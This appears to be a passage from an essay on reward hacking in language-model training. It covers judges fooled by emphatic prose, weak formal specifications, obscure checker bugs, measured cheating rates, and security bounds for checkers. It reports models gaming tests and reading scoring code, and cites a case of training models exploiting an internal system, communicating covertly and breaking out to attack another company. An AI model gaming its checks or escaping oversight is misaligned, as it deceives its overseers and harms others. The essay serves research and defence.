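So far, though, policies have found easier ways to fool a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which a language model judged solutions to competition mathematics problems. In every setup where a single policy trained directly on the judge's rewards, the policy learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell.

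Adding a second model that criticised each solution closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's rewards and training on the correct answers. The critic's output pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold and capital letters and emphatic claims that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of its visible criticism, accuracy collapsed.

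None of these tricks required a computationally hard problem. A policy has little reason to construct an argument that nobody can refute while simple tricks, such as using capital letters, still work on the judge. Better judges will resist these tricks, and obfuscated arguments may then become more useful to the policy, because a judge cannot learn to spot an error that nobody can find.

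## Whether open-ended tasks can be given something cheap to check

A developer who doesn't trust a judge's opinion can replace an open-ended task with one that a program or a later event can check. The replacement nearly always covers only part of the original task. Optimists and sceptics disagree about how large that part can become and what a policy will do with the rest. The table gives three examples.

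| Task | Something cheap to check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Write secure software | A proof that the program meets a formal specification | Requirements missing from the specification, and faults in the system underneath |
| Decide whether a drug target is promising | The result of a laboratory test next month | Whether a drug aimed at the target would help patients |
| Plan a company's entry into a new market | Sales after one year | How the alternatives would have done |

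### Specifications for secure software

A formal specification states precisely what a program must do. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that sorts every third number in a list and leaves the others alone. Its specification has three conditions. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, the other numbers must stay where they were, and every third number must be in order. If a developer forgets the first condition, a program can overwrite every third number with zero and still meet the specification. A policy that finds this shortcut gets the full reward with a valid proof.

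Optimists can point to the compression library zlib. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by one of Lean's developers, reports that Claude rewrote this widely used library in Lean with little human guidance and proved that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that another Claude agent, which did not know that anyone had verified the code, tried to break it with more than 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in it. The agent did find a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software that every Lean program runs on. It also found that a 156-byte file labeled as holding exabytes of data could crash the library's header-reading code, which nobody had verified.

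The theorem about decompression also doesn't require the library to make data smaller. A compressor and decompressor that both return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The real library also passed zlib's existing tests, but a checker that rewarded only the proof would reward the trivial pair too.

Security adds requirements that are easy to overlook. For example, the time a cryptographic library takes must not depend on the secret key, because an attacker could learn something about the key by measuring it. A proof can establish this, as the essay points out, but only if someone has thought to require it. Wei Dai's remark that people do not know every possible attack on a cipher applies here too.

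### What specifications cost and how good they are

Writing specifications takes experts a long time. Yang and colleagues spent several person-weeks on specifications for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. As a shortcut, *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* suggests writing a slow, obviously correct program and having an AI prove that a faster one gives the same outputs. This works well for sorting or compression, but the proof covers only outputs, not timing.

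Models could write the specifications instead. The best of the six that Yang and colleagues tested produced 46 acceptable specifications for the 164 exercises. That figure probably understates its ability to write specifications, because the test also required a model to prove that each specification accepts a long list of correct outputs. Even with the human-written specifications, the best model completed this proof for only 50 exercises.

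Many specifications are too weak to rule out wrong outputs. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by using an automatic verifier to try to prove that the program meets the specification and that no other output would. Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the specification requires only that the result be at least a. For 3 and 5 the function returns 5, but the specification would also allow 4 or 900, so the second proof fails. Only 76%, 61% and 43% of the entries in three earlier benchmarks passed both tests, though the last benchmark was not meant to have complete specifications. In a set of 50 expert-written examples, an earlier review had found faults in 10%, and Zeng and colleagues found problems in nine more examples.

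Their test cannot detect when a specification and a program match each other but not the request. GPT-5 produced matching pairs for 2.65% of a new set of harder problems, the best result among the three leading models tested, and many of those pairs solved a simplified version of the problem. A policy that writes both the specification and the program can choose an easy task for itself, just as it can when it writes its own formal statement in Lean. Zeng and colleagues therefore translate the specification back into plain language for the user to confirm, which makes the check depend on human judgment again.

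A specification can pass a verifier and still be of little use. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 specifications for Java programs. All had passed a verifier, and most were written by language models. About 23% placed no condition on the output. Only 36% both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs, though this is a rough measure that matched two human raters in 67 of 100 cases. Coding agents wrote adequate specifications for more tasks when they received a separate score for each kind of fault, so better feedback can fix part of the problem.

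Many of these studies assume that the program is correct, but a reward checker cannot make that assumption. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models a request and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. Of the 1,403 programs, 903 were incorrect, and each model wrote a specification faithful to the request for only about a quarter of those.

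With GPT-5.5's specifications, the verifier accepted 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 wrong ones. This checker therefore has poor completeness and a soundness error of about 4%. That error rate is for ordinary human mistakes, but training would favour whatever mistakes get through. In 27 of the 33 cases, the specification seems to have followed the program's wrong behaviour instead of the request. The model also got 183 correct programs through the verifier when it saw only the code, compared with 126 when it saw the request too. A developer who rewarded specifications for passing would therefore teach the model to describe the code it was given. Wang and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, so they might do better with them on.

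### Scoring claims by later events

Scientific claims are harder to specify than programs. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, observe that translating a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into formal terms is an unsolved problem. They propose scoring the reasoning behind such a claim against later outcomes. The policy would break its reasoning into claims with probabilities, such as a 70% chance that a certain compound will block a certain protein in a laboratory test. Once the test is done, a strictly proper scoring rule such as the Brier score sets the reward by comparing the probability with the result, which confident prose can't affect even if it would impress a judge.

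In *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for forecasting, a model predicts an event, and the system looks up the outcome at a scheduled time and fills in the reward. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that training on resolved events substantially improved both accuracy and calibration. The main drawback is the delay. A drug trial can take years, and by the time it ends the developer may have replaced the policy several times.

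Outcomes are also noisy. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that about 30% of the events a perfectly calibrated forecaster puts at 70% should fail to happen, and that rewarding outcomes alone may teach a model to repeat base rates. In the earlier example of counting satisfying assignments, a learner needed about 600 scored episodes per claim to detect an error of ten percentage points. Share prices can provide that many outcomes in a day, but trials of one type of drug might take more than a decade.

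Reddy and Karmakar try to get around the delay with a second model, which predicts the outcomes and rewards the policy immediately. This model is trained only on real outcomes, and when its predictions drift away from them, the system gives less weight to the immediate reward. In one of their training runs, a fixed reward model gave rising scores while the policy's true results fell by 90%. When they kept refitting the reward model on a small stream of true results, the policy's true results stayed six times as high as with the fixed model. This is good evidence for updating the checker, but the true results came from running programs and were available almost at once. If outcomes took five years to arrive, the second model would be an ordinary learned judge until then, and the policy could exploit it.

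They also argue that reality is the one reward function nobody can game. That is plausible when the policy cannot influence the outcome, but the policy may still choose which claims to make. "This compound will dissolve in water" is more likely to be true than "this target will lead to a drug", so a policy that picks its own claims earns more reward by making claims like the first. The developer can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance, but must then know which early results matter. A compound can block its target protein perfectly in the laboratory and still be useless or toxic in patients.

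### Forecasts and rubrics for plans

Suppose a policy recommends that a company start selling in Brazil and predicts sales of 10,000 units in the first year. If the developer rewards the accuracy of the forecast, the policy can get a high reward for a bad plan by correctly predicting that it will go badly. If the developer rewards sales, the policy may be rewarded for luck or for recommending discounts that lose money on every unit. Either way, the developer waits a year for one noisy result, which doesn't show how many units the company would have sold if it had chosen Mexico instead.

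A rubric, or list of criteria, can be applied without waiting for the outcome. For the Brazilian plan, the criteria might be that it names the main competitors, estimates costs and specifies when to give up. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) notes that rubrics give faster feedback than outcomes, and that outcomes can reward a lucky guess. It also says that earlier work leaves open how to design good criteria for forecasting.

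A policy can meet each criterion on the Brazilian list with a single sentence. A judge, usually a language model in training, then has to decide whether that sentence is any good. Adding criteria makes it harder to satisfy the rubric with empty sentences, but as with the shopper's refrigerator, nobody can list everything that makes one plan better than another.

### Language models that judge stronger models

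Whether a rubric works therefore depends partly on how well a weak model can judge a stronger one. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 14 open models and GPT-4o on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Every model answered questions and judged the answers of all the models. The judge wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict and did not see the correct answer. To keep the comparison fair, the paper used only questions that every model had got wrong at least once when measuring how often judges caught errors.

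Errors by stronger models were much harder to catch. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics answers, its soundness error (the share of wrong answers it accepted) was 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often contradict themselves, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Wrong stored answers in the benchmark may also explain some of the difference, because a strong model is more likely to give the right answer and have it counted as an error.

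When Qwen2.5-72B, a strong model, wrote the answers, discarding those a judge rejected raised the share of correct answers by at most about ten percentage points. Using GPT-4o as the judge raised it little more than using a model with 7 billion parameters.

Fixed tests have the same weakness. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared HumanEval's original tests with a much larger set. Of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, 1.5% passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, this rate rose almost perfectly in step with ability. Stronger models also write fewer wrong programs, but that may not offset the higher pass rate. If the weak model solved 10% of the exercises and the strong one 90%, wrong programs that passed would make up 1.4% of the weak model's output and 3.1% of the strong model's.

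Iyengar also found a partial fix for reward models that give a score instead of a verdict. With a fixed pass mark, 16 of 19 such models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When he reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true of only 9 of the 19. The reward models had given the stronger model's answers higher scores, right or wrong, and a higher pass mark corrected for that. But to set the mark, a developer needs a sample of answers already known to be right or wrong, and a new sample whenever the policy changes much.

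Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In the same study, for a third of the 11,015 wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted the answer. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%. On graduate-level science questions, it cut that share by a quarter. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) warns that a verifier can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones a particular model tends to make, so developers should test it on that model's own errors.

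The judge's knowledge of the field also matters. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers to multiple-choice questions before a weaker judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet split each argument into three to five claims, and Haiku could accept the argument, reject it or challenge the weakest claim. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 77% of Sonnet's answers unchanged. Of these, 84% were correct, compared with 52% of the rest.

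On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, only 15% of the answers accepted by the same judge, Haiku, were correct, about seven percentage points lower than the rate among the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it could not assess at all. When Gemini 3.1 Pro judged GPT-5.5's answers, 59% of those it accepted were correct, compared with 31% of the others.

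Even on GPQA, agreement among repeated answers was a better way to find reliable answers than a judge. When Sonnet answered each question eight times, it gave the same answer every time on 72% of the questions, and 92% of those answers were correct. This took eight calls per question instead of about three. Agreement would also make a poor reward, since a policy could earn it by repeating the same wrong answer.

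Other studies also find that weak checkers work best on familiar or easy material. According to *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a weak verifier's scores are decisive on easy and medium mathematics problems, but the scores of right and wrong answers overlap heavily on hard ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models check facts better than they produce them only when their exposure to those facts falls within a certain range.

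These measurements may overstate how well judges and tests work as checkers, because nobody had trained the answering models to get past them. Sedoc and colleagues explicitly assume a prover that defends its real best answer. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained a policy on a judge's rewards, accuracy fell while the rewards kept rising.

### Whether the checkable parts add up

Optimists expect the checkable share of work to keep growing. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that AI is making proofs easy to produce and that writing specifications will become the core of engineering. It also argues that if each component is proved to meet a shared specification, the whole system is correct by construction. A developer could similarly check a scientific paper in parts. Lean would check its theorems, a computer would rerun its code, and later events would settle its predictions,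 so a judge would assess only the argument that connects them.

Sceptics reply that the policy will learn to game the judge instead. Suppose 90% of the reward comes from proofs and 10% from a judge's opinion of everything else. At first, the policy gains most by learning to write proofs. Once nearly all its attempts pass, their rewards differ mainly in the judge's score, so training optimizes almost entirely for that score. Some common training algorithms also rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so giving the judge a small weight may not limit how strongly training optimizes for its score.

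The developer could drop the judge and reward only the proofs. The policy would then have no judge to fool, but also no incentive to do the rest of the job well. It might even do the rest badly if that made the proofs easier.

Combining verified parts also guarantees only the properties their specifications cover. Two components can each return the right outputs and still leak a secret through their timing. Every checked statement in a plan may be true even though the plan omits a competitor that is about to halve its prices. If one bad part can ruin the whole, the task lacks the ε-robustness that makes spot checks effective.

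An easy check can probably work for software, because one specification can serve many programs, and engineers can respond to a new kind of attack by adding a requirement that rules it out everywhere. The compression library's proved code held up well, and at least one of the library's two bugs was in a part that somebody could specify. An easy check is probably not enough for a plan, because the parts it can cover, such as figures and citations, are rarely what makes a plan good. Scientific claims fall in between, depending on how soon an experiment can settle them.

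A more decisive test would train policies of increasing strength on a partial check and separately measure what the check leaves out. For example, the reward could depend only on proofs that a program's outputs are correct, while a security team regularly tested the program's timing and memory use without affecting the reward. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with more of the requirements in the specification. The optimists would be right if the unchecked qualities held steady or improved as the policies got stronger, and the sceptics would be right if those qualities got worse.

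For scientific claims, researchers could train a policy on predictions that resolve within a month and test whether its five-year predictions also improve, though they would have to wait five years to find out. Plans are the hardest to test, because researchers need a trustworthy measure of a good plan to run the experiment at all. They could use a simulated market, where they can try different plans from the same starting point, but a policy that plans well in a simulation might not plan well in a real market.

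## Whether obscure environment bugs count as hardness

A partial check leaves part of a task unchecked, and even a complete one can have bugs. Developers rarely find every such flaw before training starts, but they may hope that the ones they miss are too obscure for the policy to find. If they are right, a way to cheat exists but the policy cannot find it, and the checker is safe for much the same reason as the login server.

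### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns the whole system. Only the key should have to be secret, because an army can change a key overnight but may need years to replace a system that thousands of people know. Cryptographers still follow this principle, though they may also keep a design secret as an extra precaution.

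A developer who followed the principle would assume the policy knows the checker's code. This is often realistic, because models learn from public text that includes many test programs, coding agents can open the files around them, and every reward reveals a little about how the checker works.

Suppose a programmer leaves a debugging shortcut in a checker, so that any output ending in a certain random 16-character code, drawn from 36 letters and digits, gets full marks. There are about 8 × 10²⁴ possible codes, so no policy will guess the right one by luck. The checker could store the code itself, or it could store only f(code), where f is a one-way function, and apply f to the end of each output. Blind guessing does equally badly against both versions, but a policy that reads the source file gets the code immediately from the first and nothing useful from the second.

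The first version relies on obscurity, while the second relies on a hardness assumption, which covers every method within the policy's budget. Guessing the flaw takes a lot of work, but guessing is only one method, and we know of no lower bound on the work needed to find the flaw by other means. For most bugs the upper bound is fairly low, since a capable reader can go through a few thousand lines of code.

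### Waiting for a rare accident

The argument for counting obscurity as hardness is that reinforcement learning reinforces only what the policy tries. If no episode triggers a flaw, the policy earns no extra reward from it and training can't reinforce exploiting it, even though the gaming gap is positive in theory.

If the policy triggers the flaw with probability p in each episode, it takes 1/p episodes on average to trigger it for the first time. The chance of triggering it at least once in N episodes is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which is close to 1 − e^(−pN) when p is small.

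If a flaw has p equal to one in ten million, a run of one million episodes has a 9.5% chance of triggering it, a run of ten million has a 63% chance, and a run of thirty million has a 95% chance. A developer who stops after one million episodes will probably never see it. But if the checker has fifty such flaws, the million-episode run has a more than 99% chance of triggering at least one.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reports what happens when p is small but not tiny. The company trained a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100.

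Each step used 128 samples, so "Tuesday" should have first appeared after about 625 stories, or five steps. Most of the hundred steps therefore came after the first success. The 1/p rule predicts when a hack first appears, but the hack must then recur many times before it takes over.

Prime Intellect concludes that there is no rarity floor, and that rarity delays hacks but doesn't prevent them. The experiment can't support so broad a conclusion. The starting rates match counts out of 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single occurrence. A word with p of one in ten million would have had about one chance in 800 of appearing at all in a run of that size.

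Other experiments also suggest that policies can miss flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a language-model judge a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and trained a policy on its scores. Hacking began in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It never began in the other two, perhaps because the policy rarely produced the favoured behaviour. The policy tended to exploit a bias sooner when the favoured behaviour went along with good work, since training was already encouraging that behaviour.

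EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which Qwen models learned to use only very slowly. The models learned faster when explicitly asked to look for hacks, which suggests that they had been able to exploit the flaws all along.

### Why one success can be enough

How much training reinforces a first success depends on what else the policy is achieving. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. An attempt with reward r gets the weight

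a = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the policy makes sixteen attempts, one of which exploits a flaw, and a pass earns 1. If the other fifteen fail, the hack gets a weight of 3.9. If eight of the others succeed honestly, it gets only 0.9. If they all succeed, every reward is equal and the hack gets no reinforcement.

An obscure flaw is therefore most dangerous on tasks that the policy cannot yet do. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that hacking emerged more slowly and less often on an easier set of coding problems. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps did not raise the hacking rate, so the easier problems seem to have reduced hacking, not just delayed it.

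Easy tasks lose this advantage if exploiting the flaw earns more reward than honest work, as it did in the sorting test with a wrong answer. In a second set of experiments, Prime Intellect added a bonus for the word "silver" to the reward for following instructions. The word reached half the outputs after 38 steps when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy and after 47 when they were trivial, but only after 77 when the policy could gradually improve at them.

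The starting value of p is therefore a poor guide on its own. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the attempts hack. Some policies that had hardly hacked before training still reached onset earlier than policies that had hacked more often. Using more attempts per problem could make onset earlier, as the 1/p rule predicts. Putting easy problems first also made it earlier, possibly because the hard problems then came together at the end, when few honest solutions competed with the hack.

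### When the policy can read the checker

The 1/p calculation assumes the policy finds flaws only by chance. A stronger policy can read the checker's code, work out how it assigns marks and look for a mistake. If a new model recognises the one-in-ten-million flaw and uses it in one episode out of a thousand, the expected wait falls from ten million episodes to a thousand, even though the checker hasn't changed. The 16-character code stored in plain text is the extreme case, because reading the code instead of guessing it raises p from about 10⁻²⁵ to nearly 1.

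METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a second set, about AI research, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that o3 hacked more on the second set because it could see the entire scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder.

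A cleaner comparison keeps the flaws fixed and changes the model. Jain made this comparison for the coding company Cursor in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, using benchmarks built from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. A model can sometimes find the published fix instead of working it out, so Jain measured how far scores fell when the test environment blocked access to these fixes. On one benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, scores fell by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8, each at its highest effort setting. Blocking the internet may also have removed some legitimate help, but Opus 4.6 lost almost nothing from it.

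OpenAI's models did not follow the same pattern, with a drop of 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several such comparisons and finds mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often, although their hacks have become more sophisticated. A stronger model can exploit more flaws, but whether it does also depends on its training.

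One comparison suggests that reinforcement learning makes models more likely to exploit flaws. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model using reinforcement learning. V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The models differ in all their training after the base model, so the comparison cannot isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

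The probability can even jump within one conversation, without any training. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted flaws in text games. They had models play ten games of Wordle in a row with a file containing the answer hidden nearby. Models often needed several games to find the file, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Two of the five models the researchers planned to test never found it.

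### How often models exploit flaws

Measured rates of cheating range from zero to more than half of all runs, largely because researchers set up their experiments differently. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks that agents could also complete honestly.

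| Source | Models and tasks | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| METR | o3 on a broad set of software tasks | 0.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 on short programming problems with one altered test | 2.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 on repairs to large programs with one altered test | 76% |
| Thaman | 13 models on tasks that require several tools | 0% to 13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 models on games with planted flaws | 17.2% on average |
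| *BAITBENCH* | Seven agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts | 57.1% |

So no single value of p describes a model. GPT-5's rate, for example, was 26 times as high on one kind of impossible task as on another. The figures also come from tests of finished models rather than policies in training, so they measure the behavior that remains after training.

In several of these studies, models hacked more often when tasks were harder. Roth and colleagues found more hacking as they made their games harder, and models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. This is a problem for anyone relying on bugs being obscure, because developers keep moving to harder tasks as policies improve.

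Cheating has also begun to distort measurements of ability. METR (2026) detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It estimated that the model completes tasks about 11 hours long half the time if cheating counts as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long half the time if cheating counts as success. METR considers neither figure a robust measurement.

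### Flaws that recur elsewhere

Treating each flaw separately also understates the risk, because environments share code and design practices. If a thousand environments use the same faulty test library, the policy needs to find the fault only once. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models found copies of the answers in two training environments and two benchmarks, mostly in the project's history or duplicate files. The developers had to remove several kinds of leftover material to stop this.

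A policy can also carry the habit of looking for flaws from one task to another. Deng and colleagues found that reinforcing a hack on one programming problem could raise the rate of hacking on others, and that this effect was much larger for some problems than for others. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers first trained models to have a particular character and then trained them on coding tasks with exploitable flaws. The character training did not prevent reward hacking on unseen tasks.

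Reward hacking may lead to more than cheating on tests. According to Rogero's summary of a November 2025 Anthropic study, models that learned to hack their rewards became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tolerates an obscure flaw because it affects only a few scores may be underestimating the harm if a model finds it.

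EleutherAI's experience with the Qwen models is a counterexample of sorts. The researchers suspect those models learned slowly because a tendency to hack did not carry over from one coding problem to another. They found that it carried over much more easily in OpenAI's open models.

### Closing holes

Removing known flaws works well. When Thaman hardened the test environments, for example by restricting access to files, the exploit rate fell by 88% and the models completed as many tasks as before. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell to almost zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks because the tests had also helped them do honest work.

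Hidden tests follow Kerckhoffs's principle more closely than hidden bugs do, because the developer knows what the secret is and can replace it. The tests still need to be replaced regularly, like the lists in the sorting test.

AI systems are now good enough at finding software flaws that patching may not keep up. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, helped find a bug in Lean's kernel. Rogero recounts a more alarming case at OpenAI, where models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months. The company noticed only when the system crashed in early July 2026. It revoked the models' access, patched the flaws they had used and continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon after they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

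The developer can use the same abilities to search for flaws before training, but has to find every flaw that matters. When the developer discovers a hack, METR recommends repairing the scoring function instead of punishing the policy, because punishing detected hacks also rewards hacks that the monitor cannot detect.

### Appeals, confessions and audits

Mitigation can also involve designing institutions modeled on courts. A policy that meets an impossible task could appeal instead of cheating if it attached checkable evidence, such as proof that a required file was missing. It would also estimate the appeal's chance of success, and a proper scoring rule would reward it for accuracy. After each episode, it would be asked to confess any tricks and would earn a separate reward for an accurate answer. That reward must not reinforce the episode itself, or the policy would learn to cheat to have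 something to confess.

The verifier would keep an archive of past hacks and test for them. More expensive judges would settle disputes and audit some episodes at random, including ones that looked clean. To get away with a hack, a policy would then have to find a trick that no earlier policy had used, use it without disclosing it, and escape the audits by chance.

Some evidence suggests that letting models appeal to a human reduces cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help on tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Warnings alone are less dependable. A stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from over 85% to 1% on short programming problems, but prompts about valid methods lowered the cheating rate in *BAITBENCH* by only 6.2 percentage points.

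A system with several judges makes cheating harder and less tempting, but obscure bugs still do not count as hardness. The judges may all miss the same kind of cheating, and in ambiguous cases none of them has an independent source of truth. Nobody can state the minimum work needed to get past them, as a cryptographer can for inverting f under a hardness assumption.

### Measuring how long a flaw stays hidden

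An obscure bug is likely to go unexploited for only a limited number of episodes, and that number is specific to the policy. A developer can estimate it by sampling the policy before training and counting hacks. If n sampled episodes contain none, then p, the chance of a hack per episode, is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. To keep the chance of any hack in a million-episode run below 5%, p has to be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Confirming that would take about 60 million clean episodes, sixty times as many as the run itself. The developer would also count only the hacks they know how to recognise.

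EleutherAI tried a method that needs less compute, called importance sampling. The researchers started the model's reasoning with text that made a hack more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text on its own. Early in training, the method's estimates of the hack rate were between a hundred and a hundred thousand times too low. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was three in a billion, while the observed rate was about three in ten thousand. Most early hacks seem to have been accidents that followed ordinary reasoning, so starting the reasoning with thoughts of cheating missed them.

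The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size, and it correctly predicted which kinds of hack would emerge. However, the test was easy, because it mostly involved distinguishing models trained on exploits from models that were not. The experiment also used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning.

Developers can predict the whole course of a run when the loophole is known. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to predict when a larger one would start hacking under eight new training set-ups. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. They also used the simulator to choose orderings of the problems that increased the time before hacking took over by 97% on average. But researchers must fit the simulator to runs in which they can already detect the hack, so it can't provide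 an estimate for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

Developers can plant flaws in a set of environments to estimate how many genuine ones remain undiscovered. Suppose a developer plants 20 flaws and asks the strongest available model to search for problems. If the model finds 15 of the planted flaws and 30 genuine ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, there are about 40 genuine flaws in total, so about ten remain undiscovered. The real total is probably higher, because genuine flaws that survived earlier reviews are likely to be subtler than planted ones.

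The developer can repeat the search with each new model, using the same environments and budget. If new models keep finding flaws that their predecessors missed, obscurity is unlikely to last beyond the next model, even if the current one has trained for millions of episodes without incident.

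## Security margins for a checker when the policy's compute is known

A developer who relies on bugs being obscure can only estimate how long they will stay hidden, and has to estimate again for each new policy. With a real guarantee, the developer can calculate how much compute an attack would need and compare that with how much the policy has. The developer is also better placed than most defenders to know the attacker's compute budget, because the developer pays for that compute.

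### Concrete security

Concrete security is an approach that calculates the greatest success any attacker can have with a stated amount of resources. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000; conference version 1997) uses this approach. In its simplest form, a system is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who does work t succeeds with probability above ε. A developer cannot derive such a bound for a particular key and a particular data centre from the definition of a one-way function alone.

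Bellare and colleagues count the attacker's computing time separately from the number of messages it sees, because messages are usually harder to obtain. One of their results concerns CBC, a common way to encrypt long messages with a cipher that handles one short block at a time. Even if the cipher is perfect, an attacker who sees n blocks of b bits each can gain an advantage of up to about n²/2ᵇ. With 64-bit blocks, this limit is one in 17 million after eight megabytes of data. After 34 gigabytes it reaches about 1, so it guarantees nothing, however little the attacker computes. A policy's budget also has two parts, the number of answers it submits for scoring and the computation it can do.

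Cryptographers often summarise a system's security as a number of bits. For attacks whose success is easy to confirm, such as forging a signature, the standard formula is log₂(T/ε), where T is the amount of computation the attack uses and ε is its chance of success (Micciancio and Schultz-Wu, 2024, *Bit Security*). The system's security is the smallest value that any attack gives. For example, trying 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹²⁸ possible keys succeeds with probability 2⁻⁸⁸, and trying all of them always succeeds, so both attacks give 128 bits.

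A single number can mislead when a checker has both a statistical and a computational weakness. Suppose a checker makes its random choices with a pseudorandom generator. A policy can submit a false answer and rely on luck, which takes almost no computation and works with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. It can also work out the generator's secret, which takes 2¹²⁸ operations and always works. The formula would give this checker about 40 bits, as if 2⁴⁰ operations were enough to break it. Micciancio and Schultz-Wu develop an alternative with two numbers, c and s, where every attack must either take about 2ᶜ operations or succeed with probability at most about 2⁻ˢ. They note that cryptographers usually consider 80 bits more than acceptable for s but want at least 128 for c, because attacks may get faster.

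### Multiplying attempts by error

Suppose a checker accepts a false answer with probability at most s in every episode, whatever happened in earlier ones. Over N episodes, it then rewards at most N × s false answers on average, and the chance that it rewards any is also at most N × s. Both bounds hold even if the policy adapts between episodes, because s covers every strategy.

If a checker accepts a false answer with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰, a run of 2³⁰ episodes (about a billion) has at most a 0.1% chance of rewarding even one false answer. With an error probability of 2⁻²⁰, the same run could reward about a thousand false answers. If each extra round of checking halves the error probability, as in Freivalds's check, ten more rounds keep the 0.1% bound when the run grows from a billion episodes to a trillion.

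N has to include every answer the checker scores. If the policy can test ten drafts before submitting one, a billion episodes contain up to eleven billion attempts. If the checker scores each step of a proof separately, each step counts as an attempt.

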